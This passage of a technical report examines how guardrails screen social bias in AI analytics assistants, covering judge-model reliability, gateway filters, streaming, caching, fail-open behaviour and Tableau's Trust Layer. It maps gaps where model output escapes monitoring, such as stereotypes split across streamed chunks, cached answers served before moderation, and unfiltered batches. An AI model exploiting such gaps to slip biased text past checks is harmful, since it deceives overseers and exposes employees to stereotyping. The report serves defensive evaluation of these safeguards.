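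Verdicts depend heavily on which model is the judge. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) gave 12 models biased scenarios from four datasets. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called 2.99% of them unbiased, GPT-4o 11.57% and Llama3.1-8B 33.04%. Larger models sometimes did worse. Qwen2.5 missed 4.24% with 1.5 billion parameters and 10.86% with 14 billion. The models missed more bias when the question was not negative, so they may also miss politely worded stereotypes. Every scenario was biased, so a judge that called everything biased would have had a perfect score. The low error rates therefore don't show that a judge would pass legitimate answers.

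Agreement between judges can also look better than it is. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, had three models judge medical advice and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.118. Two judges agreed on 97.58% of answers about one question but had a kappa of 0.000, because both nearly always answered "no" and they did not agree on the exceptions. Biased answers are probably rare in business analytics, so the same could easily happen there. On one set of answers, two judges reached opposite conclusions, both statistically significant, about how a patient's writing style affected the advice. The judges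 were fairly small models, and they were not judging bias.

Stronger judges do better but still aren't fully reliable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of the weakest judge mentioned and 14.7% of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger one. A judge can also be consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges, found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts often still strongly preferred answers in one position. Some judges moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a good result on a public test may not carry over to attrition reports.

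Taking a majority vote among judges adds little accuracy when they tend to make the same errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the correctness of their verdicts has a correlation of 0.5, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 81.6%. Liu and Chu found that models from the same family often give the same verdicts, so a company that wants a second judge should choose one from a different family. It should also test both judges on its own product's answers, including legitimate ones that name groups.

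## Running the checks in the routing layer

Once a company has chosen its checks, it can run them in the analytics product itself, next to the database connection, or in the routing layer, which also carries requests from the company's other applications. The routing layer is easier to manage, but it receives less information about each answer.

### Why companies share one set of checks

Hirata writes in *Enforce Content Policies at the Gateway with AI Gateway Guardrails* that when every team writes its own checks, teams duplicate work, enforce rules unevenly and leave gaps wherever a new service bypasses the checks. With a shared layer, a company can write a rule once, such as one against attributing character traits to people born abroad, and apply it to the analytics assistant, the recruitment chatbot and any service it connects later.

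A shared layer also makes it easier to change providers. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, Liao points out that AI companies build different safety features into their models because their philosophies, risk tolerance and legal duties differ. A company with its own checks can switch models without rewriting its policy, and it also gets a single log. Cloudflare's gateway labels each safety verdict with the identifier of the original request, so if someone complains about an attrition report three weeks later, an administrator can find the prompt, the answer and the verdict together.

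Gateway makers don't always build the filters themselves. Portkey writes in *Open Sourcing Guardrails on the Gateway Framework* that it is not an expert in guardrails and relies on specialist partners. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* states that its built-in content moderation uses OpenAI's moderation service and covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A customer who wants a check for bias has to write one or connect another supplier's.

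### What the layer does not receive

The routing layer often can't identify the person making a request. TrueFoundry's policies can depend on who makes a request, but Lin (2026) warns in *Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* that rules tied to an access key work only if each key represents one caller. If an analytics product uses a single key for all its users, the gateway can identify the product but can't distinguish an auditor from a line manager unless the product sends the user's role with each request.

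The routing layer may also lack the data behind the answer. MuleSoft, another gateway maker, offers a check that compares an answer with reference text, which someone has to supply. Such a check could find that nothing supports the claim about commitment if it had the two rows for sites A and B, and could also find that jobs explain the gap if it had all four rows.

Even data in the prompt may not reach the check. TrueFoundry removes the system prompt, which holds an application's standing instructions, before running almost all of its checks. If the analytics product puts the query result there, those checks won't receive it. According to Portkey's *Supported Endpoints & Capabilities*, its output checks evaluate only the text the model generated.

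The purpose of a question is the hardest information to supply to the checks. A list of stereotypes is acceptable in a course on fair hiring but not in a shift plan. MLflow attaches guardrails to an endpoint (an address to which applications send requests), so a company could create a separate endpoint with looser rules for auditors and trainers. The company would then have to control who uses that endpoint.

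A sensible division is to check for abusive language in the routing layer and run any check that needs figures or roles in the analytics product.

### What to do with a flagged answer

Each possible action is useful for some answers and harmful for others:

| Action | A case where it helps | A case where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The abusive answer about site A | An audit of promotion rates by sex |
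| Redact | A slur quoted in a summary of delivery reviews | "Attrition is 20% among [removed] staff" |
| Rewrite | Dropping the claim about commitment and keeping the rates | "Women earn 11.5% less" becomes "pay varies somewhat" |
| Regenerate | An insult that the model is unlikely to repeat | A question whose real cause is missing from the prompt |
| Show with a warning | A review summary that reports abuse | The foreign-born answer, which a manager forwards without the warning |
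| Send to a person | A monthly report to the board | A figure that a manager needs during a meeting |
| Only log | A trial of a new filter | The abusive answer, which the manager reads in full |

When MLflow's gateway blocks an answer, it returns an error with the name of the guardrail and the reason. Lin advises that applications distinguish this error from an outage or an expired password, and that they not repeat the unsafe text in the message to the user. Instead of an empty screen, an analytics product can show the table and leave out only the model's explanation, because the 18% and 12% come from the database.

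MLflow can also redact content, and TrueFoundry's "mutate" mode lets a guardrail change the text. A model that rewrites an answer can easily change the finding. Given a report of 18% attrition at site A and 12% at site B, it might return "attrition is broadly similar at both sites". Software could compare the numbers in the two versions and reject a rewrite that dropped one, but it would still accept a rewrite that kept both figures and called the gap "minor".

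Deleting sentences is safer, but it can still give a false impression. Suppose an answer says that foreign-born staff leave more often, then adds that they leave at the same rate as others in the same job. If a filter deleted only the second sentence, the rest would still be true but would mislead managers about the cause.

Regeneration has a less obvious cost. One example in Portkey's *Guardrails* retries a flagged request up to five times. Suppose the model gives a biased answer to a share *p* of questions, and the filter catches a share *c* of these and never flags a good answer. If the gateway blocks flagged answers, managers receive a biased answer to *p*(1 − *c*) of their questions. If it retries until an answer passes, the share is

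p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc)

With *p* at 30% and *c* at 80%, blocking leaves 24% of questions without an answer and gives a biased answer to 6%. Retrying answers nearly every question, but 7.9% of the answers are biased, because a biased answer can pass the filter on any new attempt. Retrying also cannot supply a cause missing from the prompt, so the product would first have to query attrition by job.

When an answer fails a check but may still be sent, Portkey returns it with the code 246, which the application can turn into a visible warning label. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform choose whether a control blocks content or only annotates it. Labels are easily lost when someone copies a sentence into an email, and users who see them on every fairness report will probably learn to ignore them.

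MLflow, Cloudflare, Portkey and TrueFoundry do not list human review among their actions, and Lin treats it as a separate control. A company that wants it would have to build a review queue itself and find reviewers who are allowed to see the data, which may include salaries.

Logging alone is useful at the start of a rollout, and TrueFoundry recommends it as the first stage. Lin suggests deciding in advance what result will end the trial, such as an acceptable rate of false positives. Portkey only logs by default, so if an administrator adds a guardrail without changing the settings, every flagged answer still reaches its reader.

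### The order of checks and the delay they add

Running checks in sequence adds their delays together, while running them in parallel takes only as long as the slowest check. Three checks of 5, 25 and 500 milliseconds take 530 milliseconds in sequence and 500 in parallel. Portkey runs checks in parallel by default. MLflow runs them in order and skips the rest once one blocks.

The order of the steps affects the outcome as well as the speed. TrueFoundry's gateway first lets guardrails change an answer, then checks the changed version. If a guardrail masks the slur in the review summary, the hate filter will probably pass it. In the opposite order, the filter could block the whole summary before a guardrail masked the slur.

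LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes a sequence in which a fast filter checks each request and a stricter one checks only what the first flagged. A company could filter answers the same way. If each filter catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent, the pair blocks 81% of the bad answers but only 1% of the good ones. The second filter reduces false positives, but it cannot catch bad answers that the first one missed.

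Published delays for guard models vary widely. Suppose a company allows one second for checks on the manager's question, which leads to two requests to the model, one for the query and one for the written answer. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* gives a typical delay of about 500 milliseconds per request for Llama Guard 3. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, measured 1 to 1.5 seconds in a deployment of that model. The table compares these with Uber's guard model and with one that writes out its reasoning first:

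| Filter | Written answer only | Both requests |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's guard model | Up to 25 ms | Up to 50 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 at Cloudflare | 500 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Qwen3Guard in Arora's deployment | 1,000–1,500 ms | 2,000–3,000 ms |
| Guard model with 400 tokens of reasoning | 2,000 ms | 4,000 ms |

At PayPal's rate, the gateway's other work would add 8 milliseconds for the two requests, so running Llama Guard on both would slightly exceed the budget. Checking only the written answer would leave almost half a second, which the company could use to parse the SQL.

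Typical delays also don't show how often calls are slow. If 90% of calls finish within a given time and delays are independent, two calls will both finish within that time only 81% of the time.

Arora questions whether guardrails are worth the delay when modern models already have safety training. This objection is fair for abusive answers, which current models seem unlikely to write about ordinary attrition figures. It is weaker for polite stereotypes such as the foreign-born answer.

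### Answers that appear before the check ends

Many assistants stream an answer, showing the words as the model writes them. A filter needs enough text to judge, so the gateway has to delay the words or show some of them unchecked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* offers both options, as does Microsoft's *Content streaming*, and both companies hold text back by default. Several gateways behave differently:

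| Service | What happens to a streamed answer |
|---|---|
| AWS, default | Holds back each chunk until the check ends |
| AWS, asynchronous | Shows text at once, blocks the rest after a detection and can't mask personal details |
| Microsoft, asynchronous | Shows text at once and signals a violation within about 1,000 characters |
| Microsoft's API Management gateway | Checks a sliding window and stops sending after a violation |
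| Cloudflare, gateway address | Holds the whole answer and delivers it in one piece |
| Cloudflare, general interface | Delivers the whole answer and only logs the verdict |
| Portkey | Checks the answer after delivery and only reports the verdict |
| TrueFoundry | Skips output checks |

When developers using TrueFoundry turn on streaming to make the assistant feel faster, they also turn off the output filter. Cloudflare's behaviour depends on which of two addresses the application uses.

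The foreign-born answer is 149 characters long, so under Microsoft's asynchronous setting the manager could read all of it before the signal arrives. Small chunks cause a different problem. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters for checks on an agent's streamed answer. Chunks of exactly that length would be:

1. "Attrition is higher at site A because most of its "
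2. "employees are foreign-born, and foreign-born emplo"
3. "yees tend to be less committed to their employer."

No chunk contains both the group and the trait, so a filter that checked each chunk separately might pass all three. A filter that checked each chunk together with the earlier ones could catch the claim in the third, but the manager would already have read that attrition is higher because most employees are foreign-born. Microsoft's API Management lets customers make neighbouring windows overlap, which helps with split sentences but doesn't remove text already on the screen.

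Holding back a short answer until it is complete adds little delay. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes the foreign-born answer of about 30 tokens in 0.3 seconds. A 300-token report takes three seconds, so the manager would wait longer for the text than for most of the filters in the delay table. Long answers also occupy memory while the gateway holds them. In Lin's account of the AISIX gateway, some guardrails have a default limit of 262,144 bytes and withhold any answer that exceeds it.

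For short explanations of business figures, waiting is the better choice. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* makes it the default in OpenAI's own guardrail toolkit.

### Old answers under a new policy

A routing layer can store answers and reuse them, which saves the cost of calling the model again. An exact cache reuses an answer only for the same request, while a semantic cache also reuses it for requests with a similar meaning. API7's *Why Semantic AI Caching Needs Policy Boundaries* (2026) explains that, by default, API7's gateway returns a stored answer before three of its moderation plugins run. The answer passed whatever checks were active when the gateway stored it, but these plugins don't check it when it is reused.

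Suppose the gateway stores the foreign-born answer at 9:30, and at 10:00 the company adds a rule against such claims. By default, the exact cache keeps an answer for an hour and the semantic cache keeps it for 24 hours. Managers could receive the forbidden answer until the next morning, and the filter's log wouldn't show it. Shortening the exact cache's lifetime alone doesn't solve this, because a match in the semantic cache can copy the old answer into the exact cache.

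The order can also change without a policy decision. Until version 3.10.3, released in July 2026, API7's gateway ran AWS's moderation on the request before checking the cache. Now it checks the cache first.

Semantic caching is especially risky in analytics. "Why is attrition higher at site A?" and "Why is attrition higher at site B?" differ by one letter, and API7 lists similar wording with different entities among the cases customers should test. The default cache key (the details that must match before the gateway reuses an answer) also leaves out the caller's identity, so one manager could receive an answer based on records that only another manager is allowed to see.

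Customers can add the caller and other variables to the cache key. If they include a version number for the filter policy, the cache stops returning old answers whenever the policy changes. Clearing the cache after each policy change is the simplest way to avoid reusing old answers.

### When the check itself fails

When a filter times out or loses its connection, the gateway either lets the answer through (failing open) or withholds it (failing closed). Microsoft states in its older Azure documentation that if the content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The only sign is an error message in the response, which the application has to look for.

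Cloudflare's gateway blocks a request when it can't get a verdict if the customer has set at least one category to block. If categories are set only to flag, the request continues. TrueFoundry offers a mode that blocks violations but ignores errors in the check, and recommends it as a middle stage before strict enforcement. Lin advises deciding separately for input and output whether to block when a check fails, since an unchecked prompt exposes data to the provider and an unchecked answer exposes the user to its content.

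A misconfigured filter can appear to work. In an example in Portkey's *Guardrails*, a syntax error in a search pattern kept the check from running, but the guardrail as a whole still reported a pass. A company should therefore test each filter with text the filter must block, and repeat the test after every change.

Failing closed disrupts users less in analytics products than in most chatbots, because the product can still show the figures when it withholds the model's explanation. A manager who gets only the table loses some convenience, while a customer-service bot has nothing else to show if it withholds its answer.

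### How the choice of model changes the result

Gateways often choose between models by price or availability, and Portkey's can send a flagged request to a second provider. The choice of model affects how the answer describes people and places. In the chart study by Mahbub and colleagues, for example, models differed widely in how often a country's name changed the ratings they gave.

Switching between models can also create unequal wording even when neither model treats groups differently. Suppose sites A and B both have an attrition rate of 18%, which one model always calls "worrying" and another always calls "moderate". If the gateway sends site A's report to the first model and site B's to the second, site A's staff look worse only because of the routing. A company should use the same model for all reports that managers will compare, and for both versions of the prompt in a counterfactual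 check.

The provider's own filter may act before the company's. When Azure's filter blocks an unstreamed answer, it usually returns no text and gives "content_filter" as the stop reason. The company's filter then has nothing to check, so its log will undercount harmful answers from that provider.

Azure also filters prompts. Microsoft lists official statistics among the safe contexts for its hate category, so a table of attrition by birthplace should pass. But 400 raw delivery reviews containing 11 slurs might trigger the filter and block the request before the model starts the summary. If the gateway treated this as an outage and tried another provider, the retailer might still get its summary, but under a different policy.

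A threshold tuned on one model's answers may not suit another's. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested guard models on replies from ten language models. Llama Guard 3's F1 score ranged from 60.0 on Llama 2's replies to 91.2 on Starling's. Part of this range may reflect how often each model wrote something harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 90 if half the answers are harmful, but 64 if a tenth are.

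The study also measured calibration, which is how well a filter's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers sorted the verdicts into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_m ÷ N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here *n_m* is the number of verdicts in group *m* and *N* is the total. If a filter is 95% confident in every verdict but right only 70% of the time, the error is 25 percentage points. Llama Guard 3's error ranged from 17.1 points on replies by Qwen to 36.5 on replies by Koala, so the same confidence score can correspond to different accuracy depending on which model wrote the reply.

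Several guard models in the study also had more than 90% confidence in most of their verdicts on a set of prompts. If their confidence is as high for answers, raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 will change few verdicts. The tests used models from 2024 and earlier and covered harmful content in general, so they don't show how detection of social bias varies by model. Lin recommends repeating the tests whenever the model route changes, which seems a reasonable minimum.

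### What never reaches the filter

A filter in the routing layer can't check a request that takes another path. A team may call a provider directly with its own access key, and some analytics products, such as Copilot in Fabric, call the model through their vendor's systems. Even inside the gateway, a rule may cover only some routes. Lin notes that a policy attached to one model alias (the name under which applications request a model) doesn't cover another alias that leads to the same provider.

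Default settings can also leave responses unchecked. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* checks only the input unless the customer changes the setting. If Cloudflare's gateway can't identify the type of model, it checks the prompt but not the response.

Portkey does not run checks on its interfaces for files, images, audio or batches (large groups of requests that a provider processes together). A company that generates 300 site reports overnight as a batch would send all of them out unfiltered, even if Portkey checks every question managers type during the day.

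Tool calls, in which a model uses other software to run a query or perform another task, need separate attention. Portkey treats their contents as text, so its output checks can examine a generated SQL query, but a filter for hateful language is unlikely to flag `born_abroad = 'yes'`. TrueFoundry provides separate checks before and after a tool runs. Its built-in SQL check looks for dangerous commands, such as deleting a table, but not for demographic columns.

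A text filter can check only part of a chart. Cloudflare's gateway reads the web address of a generated image but doesn't retrieve the image. If the model instead returns a written description of the chart, the filter can read a title such as "Disloyal staff by birthplace". It is unlikely to flag a vertical axis that starts at 11%, even if this makes site A's bar seven times as tall as site B's.

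## What analytics products say they check

A company that buys an analytics assistant usually gets the vendor's filter with it, and knows that filter only from the vendor's documents. Tableau, an analytics vendor owned by the software company Salesforce, is a useful example because both companies have published a good deal about their filter. The documents agree that it scores abusive language, but they are much less clear about bias and about whether a bad score stops an answer from being shown.

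### How Tableau Pulse limits the model

Tableau Pulse sends managers short written updates on the figures they follow, called metrics. Tableau's *Pulse Security Overview* (June 2024) describes how these updates are produced. Pulse's own software tests each metric for trends, outliers, sharp increases and unusually high or low values. It ranks the findings by usefulness, based partly on the user's earlier feedback, and puts the top three into a prompt. The prompt goes through a Salesforce gateway to the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of privacy and safety controls between Salesforce's products and outside language models. A Salesforce model scans the language model's reply for toxicity before the summary appears in the browser, an email or Slack.

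The paper's diagram of this route has a box labelled "Toxicity & Bias Detection", but the text describes toxicity detection and not bias detection. The toxicity scan produces one overall safety score from several categories, which may include hate speech, violence, explicit content and other harmful material.

What Pulse does before the scan protects against the foreign-born answer better than the scan itself. Tableau gives the model templated findings to reword, with the values already calculated. According to the security paper, summaries mention only movements over time, such as streaks, dips and trends, and never a specific value of a dimension (a field, such as country of birth, that divides the data into groups). A summary that follows this rule can report that attrition has risen for three months, but it cannot comment on people born abroad.

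Some bias is still possible. If an analyst creates a metric called "Attrition of foreign-born staff", the summary will probably mention that group. The model also determines the tone, so two sites with the same attrition could be described differently.

Companies can avoid the tone problem by not using a language model. According to the security paper, generative AI is off by default in Pulse, and when it is off, Pulse builds its updates from fixed templates. The same finding should get the same wording at both sites.

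The security paper also states that Pulse validates the accuracy of each summary, but does not explain how. Pulse stores each finished summary for a limited time and ties it to the site and user, so one manager should not receive a summary written for another.

### Tableau Agent's freer answers

Tableau Agent, the company's conversational assistant, relies more on the model. It builds charts and calculations from typed requests, and in dashboards it also writes overviews and answers questions about the data, according to Tableau's product FAQ. The model does no calculations to produce an analytical answer, according to Tableau's help page on the Trust Layer. The 18% and 12% would therefore come from the data, but that rule does not cover explanations in words, and the error in the foreign-born answer is in its explanation.

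The prompt includes earlier messages from the conversation, so a manager's remark that people from abroad "just don't stay" could influence an answer several questions later. In dashboards, Agent also samples up to 100 different values from each of up to 50 text fields to improve its responses. If birthplace is one of those fields, the sample can contain country names.

Pulse also has a conversational feature, Tableau Agent in Pulse. Statistical software still selects the findings, now across groups of metrics, but users can ask questions in their own words. The model writes key insights and suggests follow-up questions. The limits on Pulse's standard summaries may not apply to these answers.

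The Trust Layer can mask personal details before the model receives a prompt. Tableau (2024) says in a blog post that the layer masks names, email addresses, phone numbers, company names and several kinds of identity and bank numbers. Masking names may reduce bias a little, because a name can suggest a person's sex or ethnicity. Birthplace, sex and religion are not on the list, so they can reach the model as ordinary business data.

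Dashboard authors can make the foreign-born answer less likely only by uploading a text file of "business preferences", which Tableau intends for details such as the start of the financial year or the meaning of company terms. An analyst could add, "Compare attrition within each type of job before comparing sites." This instruction addresses the missing comparison that made the answer possible, but the model may not follow it. Tableau supports these files only in English.

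### Whether "toxicity" includes bias

Salesforce's lists of the categories the Trust Layer scores vary in length. Salesforce's training page *Follow the Response Journey* lists five: violence, sexual content, profanity, hate and physical harm. An undated explanation by Salesforce adds "identity", for a total of six. Tableau's blog post lists seven, including a general category for rude or disrespectful comments. Bhonsle (2024), in *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud*, lists eight, the eighth of which is "Biased".

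Bhonsle, an engineer who designed the audit system, does not explain what "Biased" measures. It could mean stereotypes, one-sided opinions or something else. Salesforce's current technical reference, *Gen Ai Content Quality Category DMO*, doesn't define it either, and describes the category field only as "Hate, Violence, Offensive etc." A customer with access to the log could look for the category there and read the text that scored highly in it.

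Of the categories with a public definition, "identity" is the closest to social bias. Salesforce defines it as content that targets a person's identity, including characteristics the law does not protect, in a negative or offensive manner. Taken literally, this definition covers the claim that foreign-born employees are less committed, which is negative and based on birthplace, but not a flattering stereotype such as "they work hard". The definition also doesn't show how the detector scores a politely worded sentence in practice.

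Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes toxicity detection as flagging "hate speech and negative stereotypes". This is the clearest statement that the scan is meant to cover stereotypes. It appears in a general list of safeguards, without a category, definition or test result, and does not mention Tableau.

According to the training page, the overall score combines the scores of all detected categories into a number from 0 to 1. If that number is an average, low scores in other categories could hide a high identity score, so a customer looking for stereotypes would do better to check the identity score.

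### Whether a high score stops an answer

According to Salesforce's developer guide *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*, the Trust Layer scans the model's text and returns it with a yes-or-no toxicity flag and category scores. Application developers and customers then decide how to respond. A "yes" indicates high confidence that the text is toxic, but Salesforce warns that a "no" means only that the detector found nothing.

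On this account the Trust Layer measures and the application acts, so the question is what Tableau does with the flag. Tableau's documents give different answers:

| Product | Document | What happens to a toxic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tableau Agent | Blog post, April 2024 | Tableau filters it and shows the user a warning |
| Tableau Agent | Current help page on AI and trust | The Trust Layer checks the answer; the page names no consequence |
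| All AI features in Tableau Cloud | Current help page on the Trust Layer | The score goes into the audit log |
| Tableau Pulse | Security paper, June 2024 | The scan runs before the user gets the text; the paper names no consequence |

The accounts are compatible, because Agent may both withhold a toxic answer and log it, while Pulse may only log it. *Salesforce*, an article by Härtfelder for the German technology site heise, describes a stricter process in a different product, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, which puts masked details back into a reply only after the reply has passed its checks. Härtfelder doubts whether such multi-stage checks will work reliably in practice.

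None of these documents gives the score at which the flag turns to "yes" or mentions a setting that lets a Tableau customer change that score. A company should therefore not count on harmful text being blocked. An administrator could test this on a trial site by putting an offensive word into a field description or a metric's name, asking for a summary and checking whether the word appears in it.

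The difference matters a great deal for a Pulse summary, because logging a high score does not recall an email that 40 managers have already received.

### What the log can and cannot reveal

According to the security paper, the log can record the user, the model, the original and masked prompts, the reply, the overall safety score, the category scores and what the user did with the answer. Salesforce's *Gen Ai Content Quality DMO* shows that the system records toxicity scores for the input as well as the output. Bhonsle explains that the system also counts edits and requests for a new answer as feedback, so a pattern of managers rejecting explanations about one site could show up even if nobody complained.

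Customers can search these records with SQL. One of Bhonsle's example queries finds every reply with a violence score of at least 0.8. Changing "violence" to "identity" in that query would give a reviewer a list of possible insults and stereotypes, but only after readers had seen the replies.

The log has two limitations. According to the current help page, auditing is available only in Tableau+, a premium edition, so customers on other plans have no log. The score may also apply to a different text from the one users see. Bhonsle notes that a Salesforce application can translate or split a reply after the model generates it, and that users then judge the new version without knowing about the original. A translation made after the scan could replace a neutral word with a harsh one.

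### Where Tableau's scan does not run

Some companies use Tableau Server to run Tableau on their own machines instead of in Tableau's cloud. Tableau Agent has been available on Server since version 2025.3, but its requests there don't pass through the Trust Layer. They go to the customer's own account with a model provider, along with a small random sample of values from each field. Tableau's masking, toxicity scan and audit log therefore don't apply, and the customer relies on whatever protection the provider offers.

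From version 2026.3, customers can put their own gateway between Tableau Server and the model. The FAQ labels the feature a beta and suggests using it to control network access, manage keys, track costs and log use. It doesn't suggest filtering answers, but the model's replies pass through the gateway, so a company could add an output filter there with a written policy against stereotypes.

Such a gateway can also identify the person asking, which many routing layers can't, because Tableau attaches headers (labels sent with a request) that name the user. The email header is sometimes missing, but the Tableau-User header is always present. A company could check that header against a list of its auditors and apply looser rules to their questions about pay by sex. Agent in Dashboards isn't yet available with gateways that rely on OAuth, a common sign-in standard.

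Tableau Cloud includes a toxicity scan, but Tableau offers the custom gateway only on Server. A company that wants its own check for social bias on every answer can build one on Server, but Server doesn't include any of Salesforce's checks.

Agent's toxicity detection also has language gaps. Tableau states that it does not currently support Canadian French, Korean or Portuguese, and other languages may be unsupported too. Salesforce's explanation of the detector lists English, French, German, Italian, Japanese and Spanish as supported. Agent also works in Chinese, Dutch, Swedish and Thai, which are on neither list. Tableau added these four in version 2025.3, later than the three in its warning. Salesforce may have extended the detector by then, or Tableau may not have updated the warning.

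The gap affects only some features. Questions and answers in dashboards, where Agent writes most freely, work only in English for now. Agent in Pulse replies in the language of the question, even if the site uses another. Salesforce tells developers to specify the right language and region with each request because the detector's accuracy depends on them. If a Spanish question on an English-language site were sent with the English setting, the detector could misjudge the Spanish reply, even though it supports Spanish.

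### What the published tests cover

Salesforce has published one comparison of its detectors with others. Salesforce's *SFR-Guard* describes a family of guard models, some of which run in the Trust Layer, and reports their average F1 scores on two collections of tests:

| Model | Public tests | Salesforce's private tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Guard family | 83.3 | 93 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 81.7 | 74 |
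| WildGuard | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 84.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 71.3 | 71 |

The private tests contain about 10,000 examples from work such as customer service, summarisation and marketing. They are closer to business writing than most public tests, but Salesforce trained its models on similar data, which the other models presumably lacked. The 1.6-point lead on the public tests is probably a better guide to how the models compare on unfamiliar text.

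The scores don't show how well Tableau's scan detects stereotypes. Some of the public tests cover bias, but the table averages them with tests for other problems, such as copyright and attempts to trick the model. It also gives a single result for a family of models that range from 50 million to 8 billion parameters. Salesforce's explanation of the Trust Layer's detector names DistilBERT, a small classifier, and Tableau's 2024 post names Flan-T5, another early design. The newer SFR-Guard models can explain a verdict and rate its severity, but the post doesn't specify which of them scores Tableau's answers.

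Salesforce says its earlier classifiers usually accept only 512 or 1,024 tokens, so it splits longer texts into pieces and combines the scores. This could miss bias in a report that names a group in one piece and criticises "these employees" in the next. The newer model accepts up to 128,000 tokens, so it can judge the whole text at once.

The severity scale hints at how Salesforce would treat the foreign-born answer. Its example of a mild violation is a request for an advertisement that aims kitchen appliances only at women. Salesforce thinks an automatic warning is probably enough for that, but it would block openly hateful language. By the same reasoning, the foreign-born answer might reach the manager with a warning attached.

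Tableau's published testing concerns accuracy. According to its 2024 post, Tableau tests Agent before every release on more than 1,500 requests, each paired with the correct chart or calculation. The tests measure, among other things, whether Agent picked the right fields and whether its chart matches the expected one, but the post gives no scores. These measures would catch a chart of the wrong column but not a stereotype in a caption.

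Salesforce tests for bias outside Tableau. Its transparency report lists 19 internal and two external exercises, as of September 2024, in which testers tried to provoke harmful output. Work on one marketing feature cut toxic, biased or unsafe outputs by 35%. A project with a partner company reduced biased outputs in generated content from 69% to 4%. The report doesn't define a biased output or give the number of prompts. At 4%, a batch of 300 site reports would contain 12 biased texts, although ordinary users would presumably see fewer than testers who try to provoke bias. No comparable figure for Tableau appears to be public.

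### How other vendors divide the work

Other analytics products also differ in who runs the filter and whether the customer can add one:

| Product | Who checks the answer | Can the customer add a filter? | Does it cover stereotypes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tableau Cloud | Salesforce | Not through a custom gateway | Advertised, but not defined |
| Tableau Server | The model provider or the customer | Yes, in a gateway | Depends on the provider and the filter |
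| Copilot in Power BI | Microsoft | No | Depends on Microsoft's setting |
| Databricks Genie | Depends on the model | Only if Genie's requests pass through a gateway the customer controls | Depends on the model |
| ThoughtSpot Spotter | The model provider or the customer | Yes, in a connected routing layer | Depends on the provider and the filter |
| Dataiku | A detector the customer selects | Yes | Depends on the detector |

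If Microsoft runs Copilot's filter at the default setting of Azure's general one, a statement that is merely a stereotype would pass.

Databricks uses different safety mechanisms for different models, so a different policy could apply to the same question in Genie after the model changes. Tableau Cloud customers face a similar uncertainty because Tableau selects the model for them.

The data platform Dataiku is more explicit about blocking than Tableau. Dataiku's *Toxicity detection* describes a guardrail that screens each question before it reaches the model and each reply before anyone can read it, and blocks anything classified as toxic. Customers can use OpenAI's moderation service, their own classifier or a general language model that answers "safe" or "toxic". The page does not describe a check for bias.

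Amazon, Google and Snowflake each sell an analytics assistant and a safety filter for developers (Bedrock Guardrails, Model Armor and Cortex Guard, respectively). The assistant may not use the filter sold under the same brand, or may not use it at a strict setting. Buyers of Amazon Quick, Looker or Snowflake's Cortex Analyst may want to ask the vendor in writing which harms the assistant's filter covers, whether a detection blocks the answer, and whether the customer can read the log.

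### The user as the last check

Tableau tells users that they are ultimately responsible for any model output they put into an analysis and share, including any bias, harmful language or invented facts. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* gives developers nearly the same advice about replies to customers, and Microsoft also leaves users to check Copilot's output.

The advice is reasonable for faults a reader can see. A manager who stops to think may well notice that no figure supports "less committed". Unequal wording is harder to notice, because a manager may read only one site's report. Pulse's emails also go straight to their readers, so nobody reviews them first unless the company arranges it.

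Tableau's FAQ says Agent is mainly for novice users and people with one-off questions. These users are the least likely to know that attrition should be compared within each type of job. The FAQ also lists "How should I analyze my data?" among the questions Agent cannot answer, so they can't get that advice from Agent.

Salesforce's acceptable-use rules also shift some responsibility to customers. They forbid using its generative AI to make automated decisions with legal effects or to explicitly predict a person's protected characteristics. A company would probably break the first rule if it let an assistant's answer automatically decide whose contract to end, but not if a manager read the foreign-born answer and then made the same decision personally.

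## What filters miss and what they block by mistake

Vendors of analytics products publish almost no error rates for their filters, so the best evidence comes from researchers who have tested guard models and moderation services on public collections of text. These tests measure the false-negative rate, which is the share of biased or harmful texts that a filter passes, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate texts that it flags. A false negative could give the manager who asked about attrition a stereotype as an explanation, while a false positive could block a correct answer because it mentions foreign-born staff.

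### Open hatred and polite stereotypes

Majumdar and colleagues combined twelve English datasets into a collection of 46,781 texts, about 70% of them biased. The texts include hateful posts, stereotypes, and statements that link an occupation to a gender. The models had to decide which demographic groups, if any, each text targeted. Meta's Llama Guard 3 was the only guard model in the test.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which is calculated from precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of biased texts that the model flags):

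F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

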